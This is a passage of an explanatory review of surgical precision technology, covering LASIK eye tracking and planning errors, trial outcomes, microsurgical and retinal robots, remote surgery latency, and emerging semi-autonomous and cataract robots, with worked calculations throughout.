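Surgeons used to correct for rotation of the eye by marking the edge of the cornea while the patient was upright and lining up the marks under the laser. Many systems now compare the iris pattern with a picture from the earlier measurement. Some, including the Teneo 317, keep correcting for rotation throughout the ablation.

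### What happens without a tracker

A small double-masked trial, *Active eye-tracking improves LASIK results* (2007), measured how much the tracker contributed. One surgeon treated 50 patients with an older WaveLight laser, with the tracker on for 25 and off for the other 25. All the patients were told why it was important to keep looking at the light.

Three months later, all the patients treated without the tracker could see at least 20/40 without glasses, and 64 per cent could see 20/20. (A person with 20/40 vision can read at 20 feet what someone with normal, 20/20 vision can read at 40.) The patients treated with the tracker saw better and had less astigmatism left, but the remaining spherical error did not differ significantly between the groups.

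Cooperative patients evidently kept the laser largely on target by holding their gaze steady, and the tracker improved the alignment further. The trial is dated because no current system's tracker runs at that speed, and its groups of 25 patients were too small to reveal a rare, badly displaced ablation. Abdelmotaal and colleagues found that anxious patients held their gaze less steadily. At least half of the treatments needed no break in firing, but a few needed as many as eight.

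### Errors that the laser cannot detect

Like the Mako's alarms, an eye tracker does not protect against a wrong plan. Eye News' *Errors in refractive surgery* summarises a series of 22 such errors in 18 patients. Eleven came from mistakes in converting the cylinder between two notations, seven from mistakes in entering data and four from mixing up patients.

The notation error is easy to make. Some clinics write astigmatism with a minus sign and others with a plus. The prescriptions

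−3.00 −1.00 × 180

−4.00 +1.00 × 90

describe the same eye, which needs three dioptres of correction along the horizontal and four along the vertical. Suppose someone copies the second line but types a minus sign before the cylinder. The laser will now correct four dioptres along the vertical, which is right, and five along the horizontal, which is two too many. The patient started with one dioptre of astigmatism and ends up with two. The laser has meanwhile worked perfectly, and the surgeon watching through the microscope sees nothing unusual.

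Patient mix-ups can be just as undramatic. Bucsi and Menke (2003), in *Patient Mix-Up in the Laser Suite*, describe a 44-year-old truck driver who moved up to the first slot of the day after another patient cancelled. Staff called him by the other patient's name, reportedly more than once, but he did not correct them, and he received the other patient's treatment. Simpson (2012), in *Medical Errors in Refractive Surgery*, presents a case in which the team treated the wrong patient, even though operating teams use a "time-out", a pause to confirm the patient's identity, to prevent this.

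The rate of these errors is not well known. The series of 22 gives an estimate of 280 to 400 cases a year, but surgeons elsewhere had performed most of the operations in it, so the researchers could not count how many had gone right. *Surgical confusions in ophthalmology*, from the American Academy of Ophthalmology, gives about 69 confusions per million eye operations. That figure covers all eye surgery, and 67 of the study's 106 cases involved the wrong lens implant, whereas LASIK does not use lens implants.

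Some machines can catch some setup errors. The Bausch & Lomb system that Chang described checked the patient's iris against the treatment file and would not start if they did not match. This check prevents the laser from treating the wrong eye or using the wrong file, but it does not detect a wrong number in the right file.

The choice of centre is another weak point. MacRae warned that a surgeon who locks the tracker on 0.75 mm away from the centre has introduced an error "which the tracker will only maintain". A 6 mm zone with this error extends 3.75 mm from the middle of the pupil on one side and 2.25 mm on the other. In the dark, when the pupil opens to 5 mm, some light would enter through cornea outside the zone. *Centration axis in refractive surgery* concludes that active tracking alone can't ensure good centring. According to Chang, the pupil's centre also moves as the pupil widens,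 by up to half a millimetre in very uneven pupils. Surgeons have also disagreed about whether to aim at the pupil's centre or at the reflection of a light on the cornea.

The laser also cannot test whether a cornea is strong enough. If the surgeon has missed early keratoconus, the laser will thin the diseased cornea as accurately as a healthy one. Software can help surgeons detect the disease. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Laser-Assisted Refractive Surgery* (Curcă, Macovei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models for keratoconus screening can exceed 95 per cent in both sensitivity and specificity, but adds that it matters whether researchers tested a model on patients from other hospitals. Even a test this accurate produces many false positives when the disease is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 candidates had early keratoconus, a test with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity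 would find nine or ten of them but also flag about 50 healthy people, and the surgeon would still have to decide about each person flagged.

### Who calculates the plan

For most of the laser's history, surgeons adjusted the prescription they had measured before entering it. They used a nomogram, which was a table or program based on their own earlier results. If a surgeon's patients with four dioptres of myopia were usually undercorrected by a quarter of a dioptre, the surgeon might enter 4.25 for the next such patient. The adjustment made up for differences between clinics, such as room humidity or how long the surgeon took to dry the cornea.

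Recent systems are removing this step. CRSToday's *A New Era in Excimer Lasers* (August 2026) describes two ways of doing so. In the US trial of the Teneo 317, surgeons entered the manifest refraction without adjusting it. This was still the main input, and the surgeon and patient produced it together. The laser's software then used a fixed formula to combine it with population averages for the curvature and shape of the cornea.

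The other way is ray tracing, which Alcon offers with the EX500. An instrument called the Sightmap measures the front and back of the cornea, the length of the eye and how the whole eye distorts light. Earlier methods took some of these values, including the eye's length, from published averages. The software builds a model of the patient's eye and traces light through it. Ophthalmology Breaking News' *Ray Tracing Optimization* (2021) describes 2,000 rays passing inward through the cornea, and a second calculation that runs outward from the retina. The software repeats the calculation to arrive at a pattern of laser pulses for that eye, which now takes seconds instead of hours.

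Ray tracing moves a decision from the surgeon to the software, which now proposes how much to correct as well as how to carry out the correction. The surgeon can't easily check how the software arrived at its proposal. The algorithm is proprietary, and Curcă and colleagues could not establish how much of it uses AI.

The old eye test, the manifest refraction, now serves as a check on the machine. The FDA approved the ray-tracing treatment only for eyes in which the Sightmap's refraction and the manifest refraction differ by less than 0.75 dioptres in overall strength. The software also blocks prescriptions for which the trial had too few eyes. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for iDesign, a competing system, gives a similar limit of 0.625 dioptres.

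Disagreement between the two measurements may be common. Wang and colleagues studied 89 eyes at a hospital in Shenyang, China, and found that the measurements differed by more than 0.75 dioptres in 43 of them. For these eyes, the surgeon overrode part of the machine's plan, setting the axis of the astigmatism, then its amount, then the sphere. Six months later, 81 per cent of the adjusted eyes were within half a dioptre of the target, compared with 72 per cent of the others, though chance could explain the difference. None of the 43 eyes received the machine's unaltered plan, so the study does not show how well it would have worked for them.

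When the two measurements conflict, the surgeon still has to decide which to trust, and the American trial excluded eyes with such conflicts. Sending the data directly to the laser removes typing errors, but it also means that no one retypes the numbers and might notice a bad measurement. Surgeons had similar hopes for a system called CustomVue more than 15 years ago. According to the CRSToday article, dry eyes or focusing on something near during the test could distort its measurements.

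### Results and complications

The most detailed recent results come from the trial of the ray-tracing treatment, in which surgeons at nine American sites treated both eyes of 168 patients with an average age of 33. The FDA approved the treatment in March 2025, and it is the newest entry on the agency's list of LASIK lasers.

After three months, every eye the investigators assessed could see 20/40 or better without glasses, and 92.3 per cent could see 20/20. The correction was within half a dioptre of the target in 92.0 per cent of eyes and within one dioptre in 98.5 per cent. Weak prescriptions were easier to correct. All 92 eyes with up to three dioptres of myopia came within half a dioptre of the target, but only 19 of the 25 with between eight and nine dioptres did. All ten eyes with stronger prescriptions also came within half a dioptre, so the trend was not perfect. After a year, 91.4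 per cent of patients used neither glasses nor contact lenses on a typical day.

Complications affected 37 of the 336 eyes, or 11.0 per cent. The most common were flap problems, which occurred in 11 eyes and which the investigators classed as mild. Four eyes had a serious event: one patient had a retinal tear in each eye, and two other patients each had reduced vision in one eye. The investigators judged that the device had caused none of these events, and all the patients recovered. When tested with the best glasses, four eyes had lost two lines on the eye chart at some point during the year, and one still had that loss at the end.

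Many patients worry more about glare, halos and starbursts around lights. Before surgery, 77.8 per cent of patients reported at least one such visual symptom, with their usual glasses or lenses or without any, and a year afterwards 35.0 per cent did. Some patients got worse, however. Among those who had no halos before surgery, 32.0 per cent had them after three months and 9.7 per cent after a year. In dim light with glare, 14.1 per cent of eyes were clearly worse at distinguishing faint contrasts after a year, though 45.1 per cent were better.

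Similarly, fewer patients had moderate or severe dry-eye symptoms after the operation than before, but the FDA attributes this to treatment for dry eye rather than to the laser. Of the patients who had no dry-eye symptoms beforehand, 11.7 per cent had some a year later, mostly mild.

Other current lasers have comparable results. In the Teneo trial, 92.7 per cent of eyes were within half a dioptre of the target after nine months, according to CRSToday. In a series of 286 eyes treated with Zeiss's MEL 90, also without a nomogram, 88 per cent were within that range. These figures can't be used to rank the lasers, because the patients and the follow-up times differed.

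The trials are also limited evidence of safety. The manufacturers ran the Teneo and ray-tracing trials, everyone knew which treatment the patients were getting, and neither had a comparison group. The investigators excluded people whose corneas put them at higher risk. No eye in the ray-tracing trial had a serious event unrelated to the flap in the first three months, but with 330 eyes the true rate could be as high as 3 / 330 = 0.9 per cent. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests because most patients contributed two eyes, which tend to fare alike. One year is also too short to find every case of ectasia.

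### Lenticule extraction

In small incision lenticule extraction, or SMILE, a femtosecond laser cuts the outline of a lens-shaped piece, the lenticule, inside the cornea. The surgeon then loosens the piece with an instrument and pulls it out through a small incision. Unlike LASIK, SMILE requires no flap and no excimer laser. Wang and colleagues name SMILE and LASIK as the most widely used laser surgeries on the cornea. Curcă and colleagues list several variants of SMILE from competing manufacturers, including CLEAR and SILK.

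In SMILE the laser determines the shape of the tissue to be removed, called the lenticule, but the surgeon takes it out by hand. Suction holds the eye against the laser during the cut, so the laser does not have to track a moving eye as an excimer laser does. If the suction fails, the laser has to stop, and the surgeon must decide whether to restart, switch to another method or postpone the operation. Removing the lenticule takes a skill that LASIK does not require, because a torn piece left behind can spoil the correction even if the laser cut accurately.

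## Robots for microsurgery on small vessels and the retina

The microsurgical robots that hospitals use today only copy the surgeon's hand movements, on a smaller scale and with less tremor. A LASIK laser, by contrast, fires by itself along a computed pattern.

EyeWiki's *Robotic-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery* puts a retinal surgeon's typical hand tremor at 156 micrometres, which is more than the width of the retinal veins where they meet the optic nerve (80 to 120 micrometres). Plastic surgeons work on larger vessels but have to sew them together around their full circumference. In supermicrosurgery, the finest branch of this work, the vessels are 0.3 to 0.8 mm across.

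### From the hand to the instrument

A teleoperated robot measures the position of the surgeon's handle many times a second. The computer passes these measurements through a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and weakens fast ones. It then divides the result by the scaling ratio and moves the instrument there:

instrument movement = filtered hand movement / scaling ratio

At a ratio of 10 to 1, a 10 mm hand movement becomes 1 mm at the instrument. Scaling alone would shrink the tremor from 156 micrometres to about 16. The filter shrinks it further, because a hand trembles 8 to 12 times a second and most deliberate movements are much slower. A simple filter with a cutoff frequency f꜀ multiplies the size of a vibration of frequency f by

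1 / √(1 + (f / f꜀)²)

With a cutoff of 2 cycles a second, a tremor of 10 cycles a second shrinks to 1/√26, or a fifth of its size. After scaling, about 3 micrometres remain. (The cutoff is an illustrative figure, and commercial filters are more elaborate.)

The filter also delays the instrument by 1/(2πf꜀), which is 0.08 seconds for this simple filter. If the hand moves steadily at 10 mm a second, the filtered position trails it by 0.8 mm and the instrument is 0.08 mm behind where it should be. When the surgeon stops, the instrument keeps moving forward for those last 80 micrometres. That hardly matters on a vessel 1 mm wide, but an injection under the retina goes only 150 to 200 micrometres deep. Lowering the cutoff to 1 cycle a second would halve the remaining tremor but double the delay. The surgeon can reduce this extra movement only by moving more slowly.

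Scaling also limits how far the instrument can travel in one hand movement. At 10 to 1, moving the instrument 10 mm takes 100 mm of hand movement, so the surgeon sometimes has to disconnect the handles, bring them back and reconnect them before continuing.

Surgeons also lose most of their sense of touch, because few of these robots send forces back to the handles. They have to judge a thread's tension by watching the vessel wall instead of feeling it tighten, as they can when sewing by hand. Eye surgeons lose less, since the forces on the retina are often too small to feel even by hand.

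### Symani and MUSA

The da Vinci can scale movements too, but its instruments are large and powerful for this work, and its camera loses detail at high magnification. Van Mulken, Schols and colleagues (2020), in *First-in-human robotic supermicrosurgery using a dedicated microsurgical robot*, give these as reasons for building MUSA, which surgeons in Maastricht developed with engineers in Eindhoven. MUSA's two small arms hang from a ring between the patient and the microscope, and each grips an ordinary microsurgical instrument. The surgeon moves two joysticks shaped like forceps. Foot pedals activate the system and adjust the scaling and filtering. A second surgeon can help by hand, as in a conventional operation.

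Symani, from the Italian company MMI, has a separate chair with two handles and a footswitch. Its instruments are 3 mm wide and have a wrist joint near the tip, so they can turn a needle at angles that a hand can't easily reach. The scaling ratio ranges from 7 to 20, so a 10 mm hand movement moves the tip 0.5 to 1.4 mm.

Surgeons have used both robots to treat lymphoedema, a swelling that often follows breast cancer treatment. Surgery or radiotherapy in the armpit can damage the lymph vessels that drain the arm. The surgeon sews a working lymph vessel to a small vein, a join called an anastomosis, so that the fluid can drain into the blood.

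Surgeons usually find and free the vessels by hand, then use the robot to join them. The surgeon uses the robot's handles to drive the needle, pull the thread and tie each knot, and chooses the place and tension of every stitch. In *The first total robotic-assisted lymphovenous anastomosis*, Imholz, Zurfluh and colleagues (2026) also used the Symani robot to free the vessels, before making four joins in two patients in Zurich. This was still robot-assisted surgery, because a surgeon controlled every movement by hand.

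### The randomised pilot of MUSA

In 2017 van Mulken and colleagues recruited 20 women with early lymphoedema of one arm and randomly assigned them to robotic or manual joins. One experienced surgeon made all the joins. Two of the ten women assigned to the robot had manual surgery instead, one because sterilisation had damaged the instruments and the other because the robot's software failed to start correctly.

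The researchers counted these two women in the manual group, leaving eight robotic patients and twelve manual ones. The robotic group's results therefore exclude the two failed setups. Two failures in ten is 20 per cent, though with so few patients the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

All 40 joins let fluid through. But a robotic join took 25 minutes on average and a manual one took 9, and the whole operation lasted 115 minutes with the robot and 81 without it. Robotic patients had 1.75 joins each and manual patients 2.17, so the sewing accounts for about

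1.75 × 25 − 2.17 × 9 = 24 minutes

of the 34-minute difference. Setting up the robot may explain much of the rest.

Two microsurgeons scored the quality of each join without knowing how the surgeon had made it. The manual joins scored higher on both scales, with 4.0 against 3.2 on one and 4.0 against 3.4 on the other. The scorers often disagreed, and their agreement on the first scale was only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. But random disagreement usually hides a real difference rather than creating one, so it is a weak reason to dismiss the result.

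A better explanation for the robot's slowness is that the surgeon was still learning to use it. The time for a robotic join fell from 33 to 16 minutes during the trial, but even the fastest took nearly twice as long as the average manual join.

After three months, scores on a symptom questionnaire had improved by 41 per cent in both groups. The adjusted difference was 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the confidence interval ran from about −13 to 15, so a sizeable benefit or harm remains possible. The women were awake during surgery and knew which method the surgeon was using. Arm size did not differ significantly between the groups.

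### Symani on synthetic vessels

In *New Robotic System with Wristed Microinstruments Allows Precise Reconstructive Microsurgery*, Ballestín, Malzone and colleagues tested the Symani robot on a latex sheet rather than in patients. After a short training session, 20 experienced microsurgeons and 20 medical trainees each passed a needle across a cut in the sheet three times by hand and three times with the robot. In a perfect stitch, the needle enters and leaves at equal distances from the cut and crosses it at a right angle.

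The robot made the stitches neater. The two distances differed by 0.17 mm on average with the robot and 0.22 mm by hand, and the needle was off the right angle by 6.4 degrees with the robot and 10.2 degrees by hand. Most of the improvement in angle came from the trainees. The experts' angles also improved, but by an amount that chance could explain.

Three experts and three trainees then joined silicone tubes one millimetre wide, with eight stitches per join. Each person made six joins by hand and six with the robot, or 72 in all. The experts averaged 6.5 minutes by hand and 11 with the robot. The trainees averaged 12 minutes by hand and 15 with the robot. Times with the robot fell with practice.

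An experienced microsurgeon scored the finished joins without knowing which method was used. Experts did better by hand and trainees did better with the robot, but the trainees' difference was not statistically significant. The study's summary mentions only their better result. Each group had three people, so one unusually skilled trainee could have produced the difference. The tests took place at MMI's headquarters. They used silicone tubes, which can't form blood clots, a common reason for joins to fail in patients.

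Together, the two trials suggest that the robot helps beginners more than experts. Experts already have steady hands, and operating with the robot still takes them longer.

### Newer results in patients

Robotic joins still take longer than manual ones. A May 2026 review, *The Current Landscape of Robotics in Lymphatic Supermicrosurgery*, covers seven studies with 172 robotic joins. The robotic joins took 25.7 minutes on average, compared with 11 minutes for manual ones, which is close to the Maastricht pilot's results. Three of the studies reported that surgeons became significantly faster with experience, and in one of them robotic and manual joins took about the same time over eight months.

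The joins seem to hold. *Dedicated Robotic‐Assisted Microsurgery Platforms in Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery*, a review from August 2026, reports that every lymphatic join in the MUSA and Symani studies it checked was open at the end of surgery. Manual joins in the Maastricht pilot were all open too, so this measure gives no evidence that the robot is better. In one group of 100 patients, surgeons switched to manual sewing in three cases. In another group, they switched in one case of 23 and had to redo 8.7 per cent of the arterial joins. No study reported a robot breaking down during an operation and forcing an emergency switch, but many did not report such events consistently.

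Surgeons have also used Symani to rebuild breasts with tissue from elsewhere in the body. They must connect the tissue's artery and vein to vessels in the chest, and if a join blocks, the tissue dies. According to *Redefining Reconstruction*, all the transplanted tissue survived in a series of 28 patients, and the arterial joins took 29 minutes on average. With so few patients, the true failure rate could be as high as 3/28, or about 11 per cent.

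*Advancements in robotic assisted microsurgery* reports the longest follow-up of an individual patient. Surgeons used MUSA2, the newer version of the Dutch robot, to make three joins at a 55-year-old woman's wrist. Her symptom score fell from 52 to 10 in a year (lower is better). Manual surgery can also produce large improvements, so a single case doesn't show what the robot contributed.

In neurosurgery, the obvious use is a bypass, in which the surgeon sews an artery from the scalp to one on the surface of the brain. *Microvascular Anastomoses and Beyond*, an April 2026 review, calls joining small vessels the most mature use of microsurgical robots. It argues that hands are most limited in deep, narrow openings, where a jointed instrument might help. But the surgeon usually has to clamp the brain artery while sewing, so a fifteen-minute delay that would be a nuisance in an arm means fifteen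 more minutes of reduced blood flow in the brain. A fair trial would therefore have to count strokes, measure how long the clamp stayed on, and check whether the join was open.

Better comparisons may come from a randomised pilot of Symani in lymphoedema and an extension of the MUSA trial. *Clinical experience in open robotic-assisted microsurgery*, a European statement by surgeons who use the two robots, lists both. It also mentions another Symani study, which has no comparison group and will mainly show how often complications occur.

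### Steadying an instrument inside the eye

To reach the retina, a surgeon passes instruments through ports less than a millimetre wide in the white of the eye. The surgeon first removes the gel that fills the eye, in a step called vitrectomy. Each instrument has to pivot where it enters, or it will drag the whole eye sideways. A robot for this work is built or programmed to keep that pivot point still.

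The simplest robots are handheld. Micron, from Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities, senses the hand's tremor and moves its tip to cancel it. It reduces the tremor at least fivefold but cuts position error by only 32 to 52 per cent. The likely reason is drift, the slow wandering of a hand that the surgeon is trying to hold still. A filter can't separate drift from a deliberate movement, because both are slow.

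Drift may be the bigger problem. EyeWiki describes a test in which nine surgeons made injections into an artificial retina. Working by hand, they had a median tremor of 18 micrometres and a median drift of 212. With a teleoperated robot, the tremor fell to 1 micrometre and the drift to 16. (The manual tremor is much smaller than the 156 micrometres given earlier, presumably because the researchers measured a different task in a different way.)

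With other robots, the surgeon and a robotic arm hold the same instrument. The arm from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, resists movement more strongly the faster the surgeon moves. A tremor of 156 micrometres at 10 cycles a second has a typical speed of

2π × 10 × 0.156 = 9.8 mm a second

while a surgeon might approach the retina at half a millimetre a second. The arm therefore resists the tremor about twenty times as strongly as the intended movement. The surgeon works at the microscope as usual, with no console or joystick. The movement is not scaled down, though, so the surgeon still has to make it at its true size.

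Teleoperated robots completely separate the surgeon's hand from the instrument, so they can scale the surgeon's movements. The Dutch robot Preceyes has one arm, which holds a standard instrument. The surgeon sits at the microscope and steers the instrument with a handheld controller, to within about 10 micrometres. Luca, from the French company AcuSurgical, has an arm on each side of the patient's head. In Healio's *First-in-human robotic bimanual vitrectomy performed in Belgium* (2024), Fanny Nerinckx, the first surgeon to use Luca, explains that this allows two-handed surgery from a separate piloting station. An override lets the surgeon return to manual control immediately.

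### Depth limits and holding still

With Preceyes, the surgeon can set a depth limit, and the computer will not pass on any hand movement that would take the instrument tip deeper. The limit is a virtual boundary like the one around a Mako cut, except that no motor has to push back against the surgeon's hand.

The system must locate the retina before it can place the limit. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to produce cross-sectional images of tissue, and some instruments have a built-in OCT sensor. The sensor measures the distance to the retina at many points, and the computer turns these measurements into a map of the retina's curved surface.

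A limit fixed in space protects the retina only while the patient's head stays still. If a stationary needle is at a limit set 50 micrometres above the retina and the head rises by 100 micrometres, the needle ends up 50 micrometres inside the retina. A surgeon operating by hand usually rests a hand on the patient's forehead, so the hand rises with the head. Some researchers have therefore mounted the robot on the head. Others rely on general anaesthesia or continuous tracking.

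The same problem affects the hold function, which locks the instrument in place. With the Leuven robot, the surgeon locks the instrument by releasing a foot pedal, and the arm stops within 30 milliseconds. These robots are arguably most useful for holding still, since no surgeon can keep a needle inside a retinal vein for ten minutes without drifting. While the robot holds the needle, the surgeon watches and controls the injection. But a lock does not protect the eye if the patient coughs, and the surgeon may need to withdraw the needle instead.

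### Trials in patients' eyes

The Leuven group began the first human trial of robot-assisted injection into a retinal vein in January 2017. The four patients each had a blocked central retinal vein, which can destroy sight. The surgeon guided a glass needle 30 micrometres wide into a branch of the vein about 100 to 150 micrometres across, and the robot held it there while a clot-dissolving drug flowed in for up to ten minutes. The needle's tip broke off in one eye, and the surgeon removed it with forceps. The trial showed that robot-assisted injection is possible, but four patients are too few to show whether the treatment saves sight.

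Mynutia, a company that grew out of the Leuven group, has since tested a successor in 20 eyes with bleeding under the macula, the central part of the retina. The surgeon placed a fine needle under the retina and injected a drug to break up the clot, which took about three minutes on average. The blood moved completely away from the centre of vision in 95 per cent of eyes. Typical sight improved from only counting fingers to about 20/90 after six weeks. However, a quarter of the eyes bled internally after surgery, and a fifth had tears in the layer of cells beneath the retina. The researchers attributed no adverse events to the robot, but the study did not compare it with surgery done by hand.

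Two randomised trials at Oxford, each with 12 patients, compared the Preceyes robot with manual surgery. In the first, surgeons peeled a thin membrane off the retina. All the operations succeeded, and the amount of small-scale damage did not differ significantly between the two methods. Separating the membrane took 1 minute 20 seconds by hand and more than four minutes with the robot (EyeWiki gives both 4 minutes 55 seconds and 4 minutes 5 seconds). In the second, surgeons injected a treatment for bleeding beneath the macula, using local anaesthetic. The time, damage and gain in vision were similar with both methods.

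The two Oxford results probably differ because peeling a membrane takes many small movements in different directions, and the robot slows each of them. An injection takes one careful approach followed by a long hold, so the robot adds less time.

Luca's first trial took place in Ghent between February and June 2024. Sources disagree about its result. Retinal Physician's *Robotic system tested in retinal surgery* reports Nerinckx's early data on six patients. The robotic part succeeded in all six. In the published study, the surgeon completed the planned robotic part in six of seven patients. AcuSurgical's *Our technology* says all seven were successfully treated, which could be true if the surgeon finished the seventh operation by hand.

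None of the seven patients had a serious adverse event. But the surgeon used Luca only to loosen and remove the gel from the eye, and did the remaining steps by hand. Six of the patients needed surgery for a membrane on the retina, so the trial did not test Luca on the most delicate part of their operations. The trial also had no comparison group.

A 2024 systematic review covering all kinds of robotic eye surgery found no difference in harm compared with manual surgery, and no consistent advantage. The evidence is still limited, as a survey of the field up to 2026 found 98 studies with substantial data, only ten of which involved patients.

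### How distance adds delay

When a cable carries the surgeon's movements to the robot, the surgeon can be in another city. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery*, tested this with injections under the retinas of 51 rabbits. Surgeons up to 600 km away used the robot on 27 of the rabbits, and other surgeons treated the remaining 24 by hand. The robot could scale down hand movements to one thirtieth of their size.

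The remote surgeons succeeded on the first attempt in 26 of 27 eyes, compared with 13 of 24 by hand. They caused bleeding in one eye and no lens injuries, while manual surgery caused bleeding in seven eyes and touched or damaged the lens in three. Surgery took about 12 minutes with the robot and 8 by hand.

About 430 milliseconds passed between a movement of the surgeon's hand and its appearance on the screen. Most of the chain was the same at every distance, because the delay includes the robot's response and the processing of the video as well as the network. If the needle advances at half a millimetre a second, it travels

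0.5 × 0.43 = 0.2 mm

before the surgeon sees it. That is the whole depth of the injection. At a tenth of a millimetre a second, the unseen movement is only 0.04 mm, so a remote surgeon has to approach very slowly.

The group has since treated one person this way. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultra–Long-Distance Robotic-Assisted Subretinal Injection for Submacular Hemorrhage* that a surgeon in Guangzhou injected the eye of a patient in Urumqi, about 4,000 km away. No part of the injection was autonomous. The network delay averaged 78 milliseconds, which can't be compared directly with the 430 milliseconds in rabbits because that figure covered the whole chain. Local surgeons first removed the gel by hand, and the remote part took 7 of the operation's 46 minutes. The blood had gone by day 26, but three months after surgery the patient's vision was unchanged at 20/80.

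### Injections that the machine carries out

An injection under the retina is a good candidate for automation because it consists of a few well-defined steps. The needle has to reach a chosen point, advance to the right depth, stay there while the fluid flows and come out again. Surgeons already use robots to hold the needle in place, and some machines can control the flow. The next step is for the machine to control the approach or the puncture.

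The best-known test compared HiPOSuR, a semi-automated robot, with surgeons working by hand in 48 rabbits, 24 in each group. HiPOSuR carries out particular steps while the surgeon does the rest. *Artificial Intelligence as a Catalyst for Cell-Based Therapies in Retinal Disease* reports that the robot succeeded at the first attempt in 91.7 per cent of eyes, compared with 37.5 per cent for surgeons working by hand. These percentages correspond to 22 and 9 eyes. Lian, Xu and others described the experiment in *Robotic augmentation of surgical skills in subretinal injection*, published online in the *International Journal of Surgery* in December 2025. Nobody has yet repeated it independently.

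The result shows that this robot outperforms surgeons working by hand, but not that automation is the reason. Lian and Xu also worked on the remote system, in which a surgeon controlled the needle throughout, and its first attempt failed in one of 27 eyes. The semi-automated system's first attempt failed in two of 24. The studies may have differed in other ways, since the manual surgeons succeeded more often in the earlier one. Still, scaling and steadiness alone seem able to produce a first-attempt success rate above 90 per cent. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would have to use the same robot in both groups and let the surgeon steer it in only one.

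A more ambitious system, ARISE, offers something close to that comparison. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers develop eye surgery robot* (2026) attributes it to the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The robot combines several camera views with other sensors to locate the needle in the eye, then makes the injection itself. Bian and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* that it succeeded in all 60 injections in eyes from dead pigs and all 48 in live animals. Some injections went under the retina and others into its veins.

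Its positioning errors were 79.9 per cent smaller than in manual surgery and 54.6 per cent smaller than in teleoperated surgery. If the manual error counts as 100, the autonomous error is 20.1 and the teleoperated error must be

20.1 / (1 − 0.546) = 44

Using a teleoperated robot thus removed 56 points of error, about 70 per cent of the total improvement, and letting the machine steer removed another 24. That second gain is still substantial, but it isn't clear that a patient would benefit from it if the teleoperated needle was already accurate enough. There were no failures in 48 live injections, though the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

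Researchers at Johns Hopkins automated the harder task of entering a vein. *Data and code from: Deep learning-based autonomous retinal vein cannulation* (2025) describes two robots, one holding a needle 100 micrometres wide and the other a spatula. Three neural networks use images from a microscope and an OCT scanner. One predicts which way the needle should move, another detects when it touches the vein, and the third detects when it has gone through the wall. The user does the easier tasks and supervises the robot during the difficult ones.

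This is an unusual way to divide the work, because the robot does the part that needs an expert. It succeeded in 18 of 20 eyes from dead pigs, and in five of six more that moved up and down to imitate breathing. One of the researchers, Peiyao Zhang, suggests in ICT&health's *Autonomous robot takes a step towards high precision eye surgery* (2026) that doctors without highly specialised training might achieve results like those of experienced surgeons. But if the robot fails, a supervisor who can't enter the vein by hand can only stop it, not finish the job.

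According to EyeWiki, none of the four retinal robots described above, from Preceyes, Leuven, Mynutia and AcuSurgical, has carried out a surgical step by itself in a patient. Machines have operated with more autonomy on the front of the eye in people.

### Cataract robots

In cataract surgery, the surgeon makes a small cut in the cornea, removes the clouded lens and puts in an artificial one. The thin capsule around the lens has to stay largely intact to hold the new one. Surgeons do this operation more than 26 million times a year, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025).

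The robot in that report is Polaris, from Horizon Surgical Systems, a company that grew out of the university. In its first trial, ten patients had cataract surgery with it, and none had an adverse event. The surgeon, Uday Devgan, sat at a cockpit in the operating room and watched a three-dimensional screen. In laboratory tests, the robot's tip was accurate to 0.053 mm. Parts of the eye are only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, so the system also uses OCT to find them and keep the instruments away from them.

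Krader reports in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* that Devgan controlled the robot throughout in five of the ten operations and combined control with supervision in the other five. This appears to be the first time that a robot has carried out part of an operation inside the human eye under supervision, though Krader doesn't say which steps it performed. *The robotic revolution in cataract surgery*, from the European society of cataract surgeons (ESCRS), explains the intended division of work. The system builds a model of the eye and proposes a path for the instrument, the surgeon checks and approves the path, and the robot follows it by itself.

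If the five operations worked that way, the supervised steps resembled milling by TSolution One. However, the knee robot's path comes from a scan made before surgery, whereas Polaris would propose its path during the operation, from images of an eye whose tissue is moving and changing shape, so the surgeon would have much less time to examine the plan.

In CataractCoach's *2745* (2025), Devgan stressed that the surgeon remains the decision-maker, but by 2026 he was telling Krader that a robot operating with only a surgeon's supervision was the "holy grail". The two aims are compatible if approving a path counts as deciding, but a surgeon who approves proposals all day may decide less than one who steers the robot. Devgan also expects surgeons to supervise some operations from thousands of miles away, where a delay like the one in the rabbit study would make it harder to stop the robot in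 time.

Surgeons have so far controlled every movement of JASPER, a robot from the Israeli company ForSight Robotics. It scales the surgeon's movements, removes tremor and tracks the eye. ForSight Robotics (2026) announced its first patient in April and called the operation the first "fully robot-assisted" cataract surgery. Devgan's operation came six months earlier, so the claim to be first depends on the word "fully". Eyefox's *ForSight Robotics Reports Fully Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery Performed Within Standard Clinical Workflow* reports the company's later count of 26 patients. None needed a switch to manual surgery, and all had eye drops or mild sedation and went home the same day.

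Neither robot is approved for sale. The two companies have reported on 36 patients in total, and neither has compared its robot with a surgeon working by hand. That comparison will be difficult because manual cataract surgery already works so well. If a complication affected 2 per cent of manual operations (an illustrative figure) and a robot halved it, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

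## Experimental robots that choose and carry out surgical steps

Knee robots and LASIK lasers can follow a plan made beforehand because bone and cornea largely keep their shape. Bowel changes shape, so a robot that sews it has to keep measuring the tissue and use the latest measurements to plan its next movement. Researchers have tested such robots on organs outside the body and in live pigs and rabbits.

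### Why soft tissue is harder

The Mako can match a bone to its scan with one rotation and one shift because the distance between any two points on a bone stays the same. Suppose two points on a piece of bowel lie 20 millimetres apart in the plan, and a pull stretches the tissue between them by 15 per cent. The points are now 23 millimetres apart, so no rotation or shift can line up both, and the best match leaves each one 1.5 millimetres out of place. Real tissue also stretches unevenly, and differently with every pull.

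During LASIK, the eye turns as one piece, and the laser removes tissue without pushing on it. Forceps and needles change the shape of the tissue they touch, so a robot's own work can make its plan out of date.

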